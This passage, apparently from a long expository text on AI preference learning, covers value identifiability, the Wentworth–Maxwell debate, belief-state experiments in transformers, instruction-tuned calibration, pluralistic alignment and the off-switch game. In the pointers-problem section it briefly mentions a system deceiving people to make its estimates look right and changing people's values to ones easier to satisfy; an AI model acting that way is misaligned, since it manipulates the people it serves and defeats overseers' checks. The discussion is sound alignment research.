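One reply is to add the missing assumption. The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that people are more likely to choose options with higher utility, which rules out the morning type who always picks what she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions are necessary and call them normative, because observation alone can't justify them. They point out that people often agree about who is acting irrationally, and conclude that people must share some of these assumptions. Another reply is to explain biases as the best use of limited time and brainpower in the environments where humans evolved.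 This could help show which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

The result therefore rules out learning preferences from behaviour without assumptions, but not with good ones. The Bradley–Terry assumption is often too simple, because it treats mistakes as random. If evening types keep accepting 9:00 meetings because they overestimate how easily they will get up, the model will overestimate their utility for 9:00, however many choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work in which Evans and colleagues infer specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the preferences. This can correct a systematic mistake if the designers include the right bias among the candidates.

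### What richer data adds

Designers choose what data to collect, as well as the loss and the output head. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) studies several kinds of comparative feedback for robots, including picking the best of many options, rankings, and scaled comparisons, which also record how strongly someone prefers an option. The table shows what these and other kinds of data can add.

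| Data | What it can determine | What designers must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous comparison per person | The share who choose each option in a pair | Whether disagreement or inconsistency explains the share |
| Several comparisons from each person, with a record of who answered | How consistent people are, and which preferences occur together | People judge afresh each time and their preferences don't change |
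| Anonymous rankings of four options, or favourites from sets of two, three and four | The sizes and scores of two types | There are two types, and their answers follow the Plackett–Luce model |
| Scaled comparisons | How strong one person's preferences are relative to each other | She uses the scale consistently |
| Ratings on a common scale, or amounts people would pay | The average utility | A rating or a sum of money means the same to everyone |

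No row removes the need for an assumption about how people's answers relate to what they want.

Richer data takes more of people's time, but designers may need only a small amount of it. If 1,000 people have each compared the two meeting times once, the designers could ask 100 of them again a few weeks later. About 52 would repeat their first answer in the uniform population, about 79 in the population of inconsistent morning and evening types, and all 100 in the divided population.

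## Whether training for prediction settles the form by itself

Besides the designers' choices and the data, training for prediction could determine the form of the preference model inside a large network. The network might learn a distribution over types of user because this helps it predict what users write, even though nobody designed it to. Or it might learn nothing that corresponds to a user's utility.

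### The argument from ideal prediction

John Wentworth and John Maxwell debated this online in 2020. Their discussion began with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of a text. Wentworth accepted that such a model would contain information about human values, but doubted that more powerful versions would keep using values as a concept. His argument runs as follows:

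1. Training selects a system for how well it predicts its data.
2. The best possible predictor would start from a detailed physical model of the world and update it on every observation by Bayes' rule.
3. If the data consists of labels, this predictor models the physical process that produces the labels, including the person who gives them.
4. It therefore has no need for a separate concept of what people value.
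5. Present networks use such concepts only because they lack the computing power for a more detailed model.
6. With enough scale, a system trained only for prediction will drop the concept, unless designers also optimise for something else.

Wentworth illustrated the third step with a system that labels pictures of marsupials. The process that produces the label "koala" includes whoever wrote the label as well as the koala, so it is not the same thing as a koala.

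The same gap appears in the meeting example. Suppose that users choose a time on their phones and that one answer in ten is a careless tap on whichever time the screen lists first. The order is random, and the model receives it as input. With 60% morning types, 64% of answers favour 9:00 when it is listed first and 54% when it is listed second. If a model ignores the order, its best prediction is 59% every time, which gives an average logarithmic penalty of 0.677. Using the order reduces the penalty to 0.672. Training rewards this tiny improvement even though the order has no bearing on what anyone wants.

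However, the more accurate model still needs the 60% figure. It predicts the effect of the screen in addition to users' preferences, so better prediction of labels doesn't by itself remove the concept of a preference. Only a complete physical model would make that concept unnecessary, and nobody can run one. Wentworth thought values were probably a natural concept for a wide range of systems, but that nobody knew how wide the range was or when a growing system would leave it. He compared this to a wooden bridge design that is certain to fail beyond some unknown length.

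Maxwell replied that the outcome depends on how engineers build the system. If two models both classify every koala correctly, their losses are equal, so accuracy gives no reason to discard the more abstract one. Engineers could keep many models that fit the data, ask people about the cases where the models differ, and let the system act only where the models agree. Maxwell also pointed to transfer learning, in which engineers retrain a network for a new task. A network trained on other animals can learn to recognise koalas because it already has suitable components. He thought locating human values might be harder but was the same kind of problem.

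Wentworth replied that a diverse set of models solves a different problem. It helps when the data leaves several answers open. He worried that the data may fully determine the answer, and that the answer is a proxy, something that usually but not always accompanies what people value. In the phone example, every model that fits enough data predicts 64% when 9:00 comes first. If the system treats these predictions as preferences, it finds no disagreement among the models to ask about. Maxwell had also suggested checking models against data kept out of training, but that data comes from the same screen, so a model of careless taps passes that test too.

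Maxwell's plan can work better if the extra questions differ from the original ones. Asking users again on the same screen would mostly produce more labels of the same kind, while asking them after a week of meetings at the chosen time could distinguish between models that fitted the earlier labels equally well. But designers would have to suspect a problem with the original question, because the models' agreement on it would not reveal one.

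Maxwell also proposed predicting what a committee of moral philosophers would endorse. Wentworth objected that this is also a proxy. Maxwell answered that the judgement of even a perfect copy of a benevolent person is a proxy, and accused him of rejecting a good solution because it wasn't perfect. By then they were disagreeing about how reliable a very powerful system has to be.

They disagreed about whether a predictor learns what people value or the process that leads people to give certain answers. They were not arguing about means and distributions. A model could represent either the values or the process with a single number or a distribution.

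### From predicted labels to utilities

The argument still has a consequence for the output form. Bayes' rule gives the ideal predictor a probability for each possible state w of the world, and it predicts the next label by averaging over these states:

P(next label | data) = Σ_w P(next label | w) · P(w | data)

Ideal prediction therefore produces a distribution over labels and the physical states behind them. To get a distribution over utilities, designers must also specify a function U that says how good an option is in each state w. The probability of a utility u is then the total probability of the states where U(w) = u. The number and position of this distribution's peaks depend on both U and the predictor.

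For example, suppose that some evening types would get used to early meetings. The predictor can accurately forecast how a user of each type would rate a 9:00 meeting, today and after a month of such meetings.

| User | Probability | Rating of 9:00 today | Rating after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning type | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Evening type who would adapt | 0.25 | −2 | 1 |
| Evening type who would not adapt | 0.15 | −2 | −2 |

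Today's ratings for 9:00 have a mean of −0.2, and the later ones have a mean of 0.55. If the mean for 17:00 is 0.4 under both, an assistant that maximises today's ratings picks 17:00, and one that maximises the later ratings picks 9:00. The same predictor supplies both distributions and can be correct about both, so making it more accurate wouldn't settle which set of ratings is the user's utility.

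Wentworth draws a similar distinction in the essay *Alignment By Default*. He argues that any model that predicts people well enough must, in principle, contain their values somewhere, whatever kind of model it is and however it represents the world. In the same way, a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about the trees, but it doesn't identify which molecules make up a tree. The hard part is specifying where the values are in the model, and predictive power alone doesn't do this.

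The form also matters when someone searches a network for human values. Wentworth writes that we don't know the "type signature" of the thing we are looking for. In programming, a type signature specifies what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. Values might be a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, or they might order only some pairs of outcomes, as in the partial orders that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. Wentworth thinks human values probably aren't a utility function, so a researcher who searched for one number per outcome might miss them.

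He is more optimistic about real networks than about the ideal predictor. Many networks represent trees simply, such as by the activity of a single neuron. He attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about a group of atoms that matters far away from it. Such summaries help a network with limited capacity, whereas a simulation of every molecule doesn't need them. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with a simple representation of human values.

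Further training on people's labels could then lead a system to use this representation as a shortcut. The labels would have to be good enough to favour it over other shortcuts, but noisy enough to keep the system from learning the labelling process instead. Wentworth concedes that it may be impossible to meet both conditions, and gives the approach a 10–20% chance of working even if the representation is there. His figures are personal estimates. If both conditions can be met, collecting more labels could still lead the system to learn the labelling process, as it would in the phone example once there were enough answers to reveal the effect of screen order.

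### The pointers problem

The difficulty of telling a system which part of its model to serve is known as the pointers problem. Demski's essay *The Pointers Problem* separates it into five linked difficulties:

- People can't evaluate options well enough for their evaluations to be the right target.
- Designers can't write out human values in full, so they need a small amount of information that points at them. In machine learning, this means choosing a loss.
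- Behaviour doesn't identify values, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.
- The system may not share the concepts in which people express their values.
- A system that is uncertain about people's values may have an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

The mismatch of concepts bears most directly on output form. Demski takes from Wentworth the claim that values are a function of latent variables, meaning hidden quantities that people's models of the world use to explain what they observe. His example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition, though many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI system might model all these problems in detail but have no variable for depression. If people asked it to reduce depression, it would have to work out what in its own model they meant.

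"Morning type" could be a variable of this kind. A detailed model might predict a user's answers from a joint distribution over her bedtime, her commute and the season, without any variable for her type. It might predict her answers better than the two-type model, but it wouldn't give a probability that she is a morning type until someone defined the term using those factors.

Wentworth suggests translating between the two sets of concepts as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that a system should then fail gracefully rather than use the best available. He proposes testing instead whether people have reason to believe that the system's estimates of depression correlate with the truth. The test shouldn't be correlation with people's own estimates, because a system could achieve that by deceiving them. People might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's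 judgement of depression more than their own, and could come to trust a system in the same way.

This test depends on what people would count as a better estimate, so it can't come from the prediction loss. Even if training for prediction always produced distributions, designers would therefore still have to decide which variable the distribution should describe.

### Belief states in trained networks

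Experiments have tested a narrower claim, that training a network for prediction makes it represent distributions over hidden causes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the past that is as useful for predicting the future as the whole past. Researchers usually study belief states with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step.

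For example, suppose a user goes through early and late phases, and each day stays in the same phase with a probability of 0.9. She accepts a 9:00 meeting with a probability of 0.8 in an early phase and 0.2 in a late one. An observer who initially considers the phases equally likely and sees her accept today's meeting should give an early phase a probability of 0.8 today and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 tomorrow. The predicted probability that she accepts tomorrow's meeting is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. The belief state for tomorrow is the distribution over phases, 0.74 early and 0.26 late. A network trained on her answers outputs only the 0.644, but it could use the belief state to compute it.

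Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, on processes with three to five hidden states. They calculated the correct belief state for every input and fitted a linear map to these beliefs from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. For one process, the correct beliefs form a fractal in a plane, and the map recovered this fractal from 64-dimensional activations. The fractal disappeared when the researchers randomly matched beliefs to the wrong inputs.

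The researchers used a second process to test whether the network stored only its next prediction. This process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the network must retain the first to predict the third. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers could recover these beliefs only by combining all the layers. The last layer had lost some of the distinctions, so a new output head attached there could not have produced the full distribution.

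These findings support the idea that the system settles the form, since nobody trained the networks to represent beliefs. But good prediction doesn't require the form that the researchers found. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without encoding the belief states linearly. The linear encoding therefore seems to come from both the goal of accurate prediction and the usual way of training networks.

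The data also affects which hidden causes are useful to represent. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn beliefs over the states of a minimal one. With one anonymous answer per user, the minimal process for the meeting data is a biased coin with a single state, so a network can predict the answers without representing morning and evening types. If the data included repeated answers from the same user, inferring her type would help predict her next answer. Shai and colleagues similarly expect language models to infer from the text so far both which user they are dealing with and that user's current state.

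Later work extends the finding to large models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, without retraining the language models. Thirty of these processes were new, so the language models had probably never seen them. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, linear maps recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and process.

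Balcells and colleagues also changed the beliefs inside the models by replacing the activations at the last ten positions with those for a different belief. The predictions moved towards what the new belief implied, which did not happen when they inserted a random belief. In most cases, a separate read-out fitted to an inner layer predicted the sequence better than the model's own output, which suggests that the models contained information their outputs didn't fully use. The researchers had selected simple processes that the models could predict well, and they caution that a linear map can appear to find structure that the model doesn't encode.

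The evidence is weaker for more natural text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had one language model write ordinary-looking documents while an eight-state hidden variable slightly altered its activations at each token (a word or part of a word). The variable stayed in the same state for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to one of two neighbouring states. A new model with 110 million parameters learned from about 102 million tokens of this text. A linear map recovered the correct beliefs only partly, with an R² of 0.49. Its most probable state was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew how the text was made.

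Jerpelea also trained a model on text where the variable could jump to any other state. This model reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. Most of the 0.49 therefore comes from recognising the eight states in the text, and only about 0.08 from learning how they follow one another. Someone's preferences might likewise affect what they write only slightly, and training a model to predict their writing would then give it only a rough estimate of those preferences.

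Training may also favour marginal over joint distributions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which five hidden processes ran in parallel and jointly determined each symbol. A joint distribution over all five processes varies in 242 dimensions, but the five marginal distributions together vary in only ten. When the processes were independent, the marginal distributions lost no information, and about ten dimensions explained 95% of the variance in the trained network's activations. Larger networks with room for the full joint distribution gave similar results.

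When the processes were linked, the networks still learned separate distributions first, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and then gradually added the missing dimensions. For example, if 60% of users are morning types, and 80% of morning types and 30% of evening types have young children, separate distributions would put the probability that a user is a morning type with young children at 0.36 instead of 0.48. Whether a network represents this link could depend on how long designers train it and how much the link improves prediction.

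Designers can also intervene more directly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state, aiming to produce belief states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied processes that influence each other and found separate beliefs that researchers could change one at a time. None of these experiments measured what people want. They show that prediction can produce distributions over hidden causes, but those causes may not include the ones a designer would call values.

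### How instruction tuning narrows the output

A language model outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Pretraining fits this distribution to large amounts of text using the logarithmic score. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and give replies that raters like. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this instruction tuning.

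They used three model families and seven datasets. Most of the datasets record how people's answers to a question were distributed, and one contains random draws from an urn. The researchers recorded the probabilities that a model gave to the permitted answers, rescaled them to add up to one, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution. This divergence is zero when two distributions match. If 60% of users chose a 9:00 meeting and 40% chose another time, but a model always answered 9:00, the divergence would be 0.16 with natural logarithms or 0.24 with base 2.

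| Test | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global opinion questions, Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Global opinion questions, Qwen3 (14B) | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Global opinion questions, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Average of seven datasets and three families | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

Instruction tuning increased the divergence in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on the urn draws. Sorensen and colleagues attribute most of the increase to "low-entropy, spiky distributions", which put too much probability on a few answers.

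The size of the effect depends on the training recipe. On five multiple-choice datasets, the instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were always worse calibrated than the pretrained ones: their stated probabilities matched their accuracy less well. For Llama, instruction tuning made calibration worse on one dataset and better on the other four. This is evidence that calibration depends on training choices rather than on a fixed tendency of language models, though the three families also differ in other ways.

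A model can get better at predicting a person's answer while getting worse at assigning probabilities to the possible answers. In one test, models received a few of a person's earlier preferences among chatbot replies and had to predict the next one. Instruction tuning raised Gemma's accuracy from 38.0% to 44.6%, but also raised its average logarithmic penalty from 1.62 to 4.94. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 20% to 0.7%. A designer who needed the probabilities would therefore prefer the pretrained model, despite its lower accuracy.

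The models also became worse at adapting to examples in general. Across 76 comparisons on tasks such as predicting a particular person's answers, instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 and increased it in seven. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that the tuned models may have strong prior tendencies that examples can't easily override, or that training may have focused too much on tasks with a single right answer.

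Reward maximisation can also narrow a distribution. Reinforcement learning often combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If β is the weight of this penalty, the optimal odds between two answers after training are the original odds multiplied by e^(reward gap/β). Suppose a pretrained model answers 9:00 with probability 0.6, matching the population, and a Bradley–Terry reward model gives 9:00 a score 0.405 higher. With β = 1, the probability of 9:00 rises to 69%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99%. Both results are optimal under the training objective, but neither matches the population.

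The form of the query affects how much of the pretrained distribution a designer can get out of a model. Sorensen and colleagues asked for 100 answers to each of 22 tasks with many valid answers. Given only a description of the task, pretrained models produced valid answers less than 20% of the time. Instruction-tuned models did so more than 70% of the time, but Gemma and Qwen gave only about five or six different valid answers per 100. With three examples added, pretrained models gave an average of 44 different valid answers and instruction-tuned models gave 21.

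In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) describes a different way to represent a person's preferences. A model reads some of the person's judgements and writes a description of values that could explain them, which another model can use to predict further judgements. These descriptions preserved more than 70% of the predictive information in the original judgements, and people can read and edit them more easily than a network's activations.

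Sorensen and colleagues propose spectrum tuning, which trains a model on tasks where the right answer is a distribution. The data comes from more than 40 sources, including surveys, individuals' judgements and random draws. Each training sequence describes a task, then gives several answers in random order, and the logarithmic loss applies only to the answers. The resulting models matched the true distributions better than pretrained models did in ten of the 21 comparisons, about equally well in ten and worse in one.

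The choice of data made a clear difference. With about 3,900 training sequences, the average divergence was 0.086 for spectrum data and 0.111 for data that tested knowledge and ability. With all 38,800 sequences of spectrum data, it fell to 0.069, whether training began from the pretrained or the instruction-tuned model. The average had been 0.228 after instruction tuning, so the narrowing that instruction tuning caused was reversible, at least on these tests.

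## What to ask of a preference model, and what the answer changes

What a preference model should return from the distribution it has learned depends on how it will be used. A planner may need the mean utility of each option, or a low quantile if bad outcomes matter most. A program that simulates users needs samples. An assistant that knows whom it serves needs that person's scores, and one that doesn't know its user's preferences needs to work out whether to ask. Different queries to the same model can lead to different choices, even when the distribution is correct.

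### Five queries about one meeting

The table shows five queries applied to the morning and evening types. The last column gives users' average utility if the assistant acts on the answer.

| Query | 9:00 | 17:00 | Choice | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.2 | 0.4 | 17:00 | 0.4 |
| 25% quantile | −2 | 0 | 17:00 | 0.4 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 9:00 | −0.2 |
| One randomly drawn type, used for both times | 1 or −2 | 0 or 1 | 9:00 in 60% of runs, 17:00 in 40% | 0.04 |
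| Scores for the user's actual type | 1 or −2 | 0 or 1 | The time she prefers | 1 |

Learning a whole distribution postpones the choice of summary but doesn't remove it. A designer who uses the pinball loss must choose the quantile before training. With a distribution, she can choose it afterwards, and different programs can use different quantiles. But the 25% quantile still favours 17:00 and the median still favours 9:00, and the distribution doesn't determine which one an assistant should follow.

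Caution can also substantially lower average utility. If evening types gave 9:00 a utility of −0.1 instead of −2, the mean for 9:00 would rise to 0.56, above the 0.4 for 17:00. The 25% quantile would still be higher for 17:00, at 0 compared with −0.1. An assistant that chose by the quantile would give up 0.16 of average utility to avoid a possible loss of 0.1.

Sampling does badly here because the drawn type matches the user's actual type only 52% of the time. Sampling is better suited to imitating a varied population than to serving one person.

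### The value of asking

Suppose the assistant can ask a question that reveals the user's type but costs 0.1 in utility because it interrupts her. A morning type then gets 9:00 and an evening type gets 17:00. Both outcomes have a utility of 1, so asking yields 0.9, compared with 0.4 for the best choice without asking. In general, such a question is worth asking when

E[max_a u(a)] − c > max_a E[u(a)]

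where u(a) is the utility of option a, c is the cost of the question and E averages over everything the assistant doesn't know. On the left, the assistant learns the utilities and then picks the best option. On the right, it picks the option that is best on average. The two averages are 1 and 0.4 for the meeting, so the assistant should pay up to 0.6 for the answer.

The mean utilities are enough to make an immediate decision, as an earlier section showed, but not to decide whether to ask the user first. If the assistant knew that a user's utilities were exactly −0.2 for 9:00 and 0.4 for 17:00, a question would teach it nothing and reduce the utility from 0.4 to 0.3. The means are the same as before, but now the assistant shouldn't ask.

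The two marginal distributions aren't enough either. If the two utilities were independent, there would be a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% chance that 9:00 was worth −2 and 17:00 was worth 0. In that case, even a fully informed assistant could get at most 0. It could get 1 in all other cases, so asking would yield 0.76 − 0.1 = 0.66.

Other joint distributions with the same marginals can give any value between 0.5 and 0.9. Asking is worthwhile across that range when the penalty for asking is 0.1, but the decision can depend on the joint distribution when the penalty is larger. With a penalty of 0.4, asking yields 0.6 for the actual morning and evening types, but an assistant that assumed independence would calculate 0.36 and decide not to ask.

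An interface for deciding whether to ask the user a question therefore needs the joint distribution of preferences, which an ensemble or a variational model can supply at least roughly. A person who reviews the assistant's decisions needs the same information. Separate charts for the two meeting times would show her that users disagree about each one, but not that asking one question would almost always lead to a good meeting.

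The assistant also needs a model of how people answer. If the user names the wrong type 10% of the time, asking yields 0.72 instead of 0.9. If both types would answer the same way, the question is useless and asking yields 0.3.

### Cautious scores and rejected cases

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained distributional models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, then tested a cautious query that ranks replies by their 1% quantile score instead of their mean score. For a bell curve, the 1% quantile is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. The table shows how often the harmful reply to a jailbreak scored higher than the safe one, and how often the model agreed with human judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

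| Model and query | Harmful reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Bins, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Bins, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The single-score model trained only on harmlessness labels was much safer, but its helpfulness accuracy was 49.5%, about the same as guessing. The cautious query provided part of that safety with little or no loss of helpfulness, and it didn't require information about which criterion each label was based on.

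Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the conflict between the two criteria. A harmful reply can score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so its distribution of scores is wide and its low quantile is poor. Scoring replies by their low quantile would penalise any reply that divided the labellers. If they had disagreed mainly about humour, it would have penalised jokes. The experiment compared scores for fixed pairs of replies, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the low-quantile scores would behave.

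*Diffusion Reward Models* reports a milder form of caution, which subtracts 0.4 standard deviations from each reply's mean score and chooses the reply with the highest result. This improved all nine best-of-N comparisons, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. With 32 candidate replies, for example, average accuracy on tests of correctness rose from 57.64% to 57.80%. The small penalty may partly explain the small gain. The benchmarks also don't target the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that jailbreaks exploit.

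Rejecting uncertain cases helped more. For a choice between two replies, the researchers estimated from the samples how often one would score above the other, and treated a result near 50% as uncertain. For best-of-N, they estimated how often the runner-up would beat the winner. They then discarded the most uncertain 30% of cases and measured accuracy on the rest.

| Task | All cases | Most certain 70% |
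|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, pairs | 80.80% | 88.11% |
| Harmlessness, pairs | 73.97% | 78.52% |
| Mathematics, best-of-N | 50.78% | 56.98% |
| Programming, best-of-N | 69.43% | 70.42% |

The average gain across five tests of correctness, including the two best-of-N tasks in the table, was 2.81 points. The figures imply that accuracy was about 64% on the discarded helpfulness pairs, compared with 88% on those kept, and about 67% on the discarded programming pairs. For programming, then, the spread of the samples barely separated good decisions from bad ones.

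These gains are relative to answering every case. A model that gives single scores could also reject cases where the two scores are close, so the gains alone don't show that rejection needs a distribution.

Rejection is useful only if someone else can handle the rejected cases, for example by asking the user. A probability near 50% is a crude guide to when asking is worthwhile, because it doesn't reflect the stakes. If every utility in the meeting example were a hundredth as large, the user's type would be just as uncertain, but learning it would gain only 0.006, less than the 0.1 lost by asking.

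### Reading a judge's whole distribution

Designers can get a distribution from a language-model judge without training a new output head. When the judge gives a score from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each score before it prints one. Most systems keep only the printed score, which is usually the most probable one.

Suppose a judge's most probable score for each of two replies, A and B, is 7, with a probability of 0.4. For A, the remaining probability is 0.35 on 6 and 0.25 on 5. For B, it is 0.35 on 8 and 0.25 on 9. The most probable scores are the same, but the mean score is 6.15 for A and 7.85 for B.

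*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's distribution over answers with its top answer, using GPT-4o and three smaller judges. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each reply separately without giving an explanation, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

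About 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained came from breaking ties. Llama's top scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half right. The mean picked the better reply in 69% of those pairs. Where the top scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. The mean was better here because it gave a finer score, which it can do even if the distribution doesn't describe disagreement among people.

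Cautious scoring, which subtracts a measure of downside spread from the mean, made little difference to accuracy compared with using the mean alone. On RewardBench, it raised accuracy by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. On MT-Bench, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered Llama's by 0.1.

The timing of the summary sometimes mattered more. Language-model judges often favour a reply because of its position, so Wang and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders. In one test on RewardBench, Llama could call either reply better or declare a tie. Taking the most probable verdict from each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy. Averaging the two probability distributions first and then taking the most probable verdict gave 73.1%. When the two orders led to opposite verdicts, the probabilities still showed which preference was stronger.

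Asking a judge to explain its score before giving it can remove this information. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench replies separately, writing an explanation first reduced the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. Judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases across the scoring tests that used the mean. But the smaller judges needed the explanation when they had to pick the better of two replies without scoring them. Wang and colleagues tried only one prompt design for each setting. Their judges all date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may differ for newer models trained to reason at length.

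The judges' distributions only weakly predicted how much people disagreed. On a set of replies that several people had rated, the rank correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's scores and the spread of the human ratings was 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was close to zero for complexity and verbosity. GPT-4o's full distribution was still closer to the human ratings of helpfulness than its mean or top score was.

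Peaks in a judge's distribution can also come from the way it writes numbers. The distributions had many more peaks on a scale from 1 to 99 than on a scale from 1 to 9, and Wang and colleagues traced much of this to a preference for round numbers. In one test, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of five but only 0.002 to each number adjacent to a multiple of five. A designer who took these peaks for groups of people would wrongly infer a group at every multiple of five.

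A judge that scores two replies in one prompt could in principle give a joint distribution over their scores. The system would insert each possible score for the first reply and read the probabilities of each score for the second. With nine possible scores, this takes nine continuations, which Wang and colleagues considered too expensive for models they could reach only through a paid service. They inserted only the most probable first score. For replies scored in separate prompts, they treated the scores as independent in most of their calculations.

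### Three targets for a divided population

Asking one person a question doesn't reveal what everyone else wants. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) sets out three possible targets for language models that serve people with different values, and each target needs a different query.

An assistant that aims for Overton pluralism gives all the reasonable answers, either as a list or combined in one reply. The term is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. The assistant would present both 9:00 and 17:00 and explain whom each one suits. To find these answers, it needs to know the best option for each type of user.

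A list of the two meeting times with the highest mean utility could omit one type's favourite. For example, if a midday meeting had a utility of 0.5 for both types, the list would contain midday and 17:00 but not the morning types' favourite.

The share of the population that favors an answer doesn't settle whether it belongs in the list. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reference as a set of viewpoints that people have judged relevant or defensible, which need not be a frequency distribution. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that a badly defined window can create false balance, where a reply presents a weak position as equal to a strong one. A preference model can show what each group likes, but someone still has to decide which positions are reasonable.

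Designers can produce such replies by combining contributions from several models, each representing one community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier system of this kind needed another model to merge the contributions, and proposes training a single small model to do the whole task.

Steerable pluralism means the model adopts a particular perspective on request. The query is for a score conditional on a person or group, such as the utility of 9:00 for an evening type. A model that outputs only population averages can't provide this score.

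A model that recommended 9:00 to evening types and 17:00 to morning types would respond to the request but get both groups wrong, so a change in the output isn't enough to show success. Correct choices can also mislead, because models that reach them by different reasoning might choose differently in a new situation. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined organisations with different decision policies and found that, in one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely their reasoning followed the intended policy.

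Distributional pluralism aims to reproduce how often people give each answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* writes the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is a question, y an answer, g the reference population, M the model and H the people. The query is a sample. For the meeting, the model should draw a type and return that type's favourite, which gives 9:00 in 60% of runs. It must use the same type to score both times, because independent draws from the two marginals wouldn't reproduce the 60%.

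The human distribution is itself an estimate from a limited number of answers. Language models that have only been pretrained may be a useful starting point, since *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they partly match the opinions in their training data. Instruction tuning often weakens this match, as the previous section's comparison of pretrained and tuned models showed.

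None of the three targets settles the time of a meeting that everyone must attend. A list leaves the choice open, steering requires someone to say whose perspective counts, and sampling yields only 0.04 on average. A group that needs one answer still needs a rule for combining preferences, such as averaging utilities or voting.

### Uncertainty as a source of caution

Some researchers hope that representing uncertainty about people's values will make a system safer. Two 2017 papers by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the main arguments.

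*Inverse Reward Design* starts from the observation that designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind, so the system should treat that function as evidence about what they want, not as a complete description of it. In the paper's example, designers prepare a robot for terrain with grass and dirt paths, but it later encounters lava. Their reward function worked well on the original terrain regardless of how they valued lava, so it provides no evidence about lava, and a cautious robot goes around it.

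The robot's caution comes from how it queries the preference model as well as from the model's uncertainty. Suppose crossing the lava is equally likely to have a utility of −10, 0 or 10. The mean is 0, so a robot that maximises mean utility would cross whenever that saved any time. A robot that judges routes by a low quantile of their utility would take the longer route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a risk-averse planner for this reason.

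*The Off-Switch Game* argues that a robot can have reason to defer to a person even if it isn't risk-averse. The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person knows the action's utility u and permits the action only when u is positive, deferring has an expected utility of E[max(u, 0)]. This is at least as high as the expected utility of acting, E[u], and of switching off, 0. Deferring is strictly better than both if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative.

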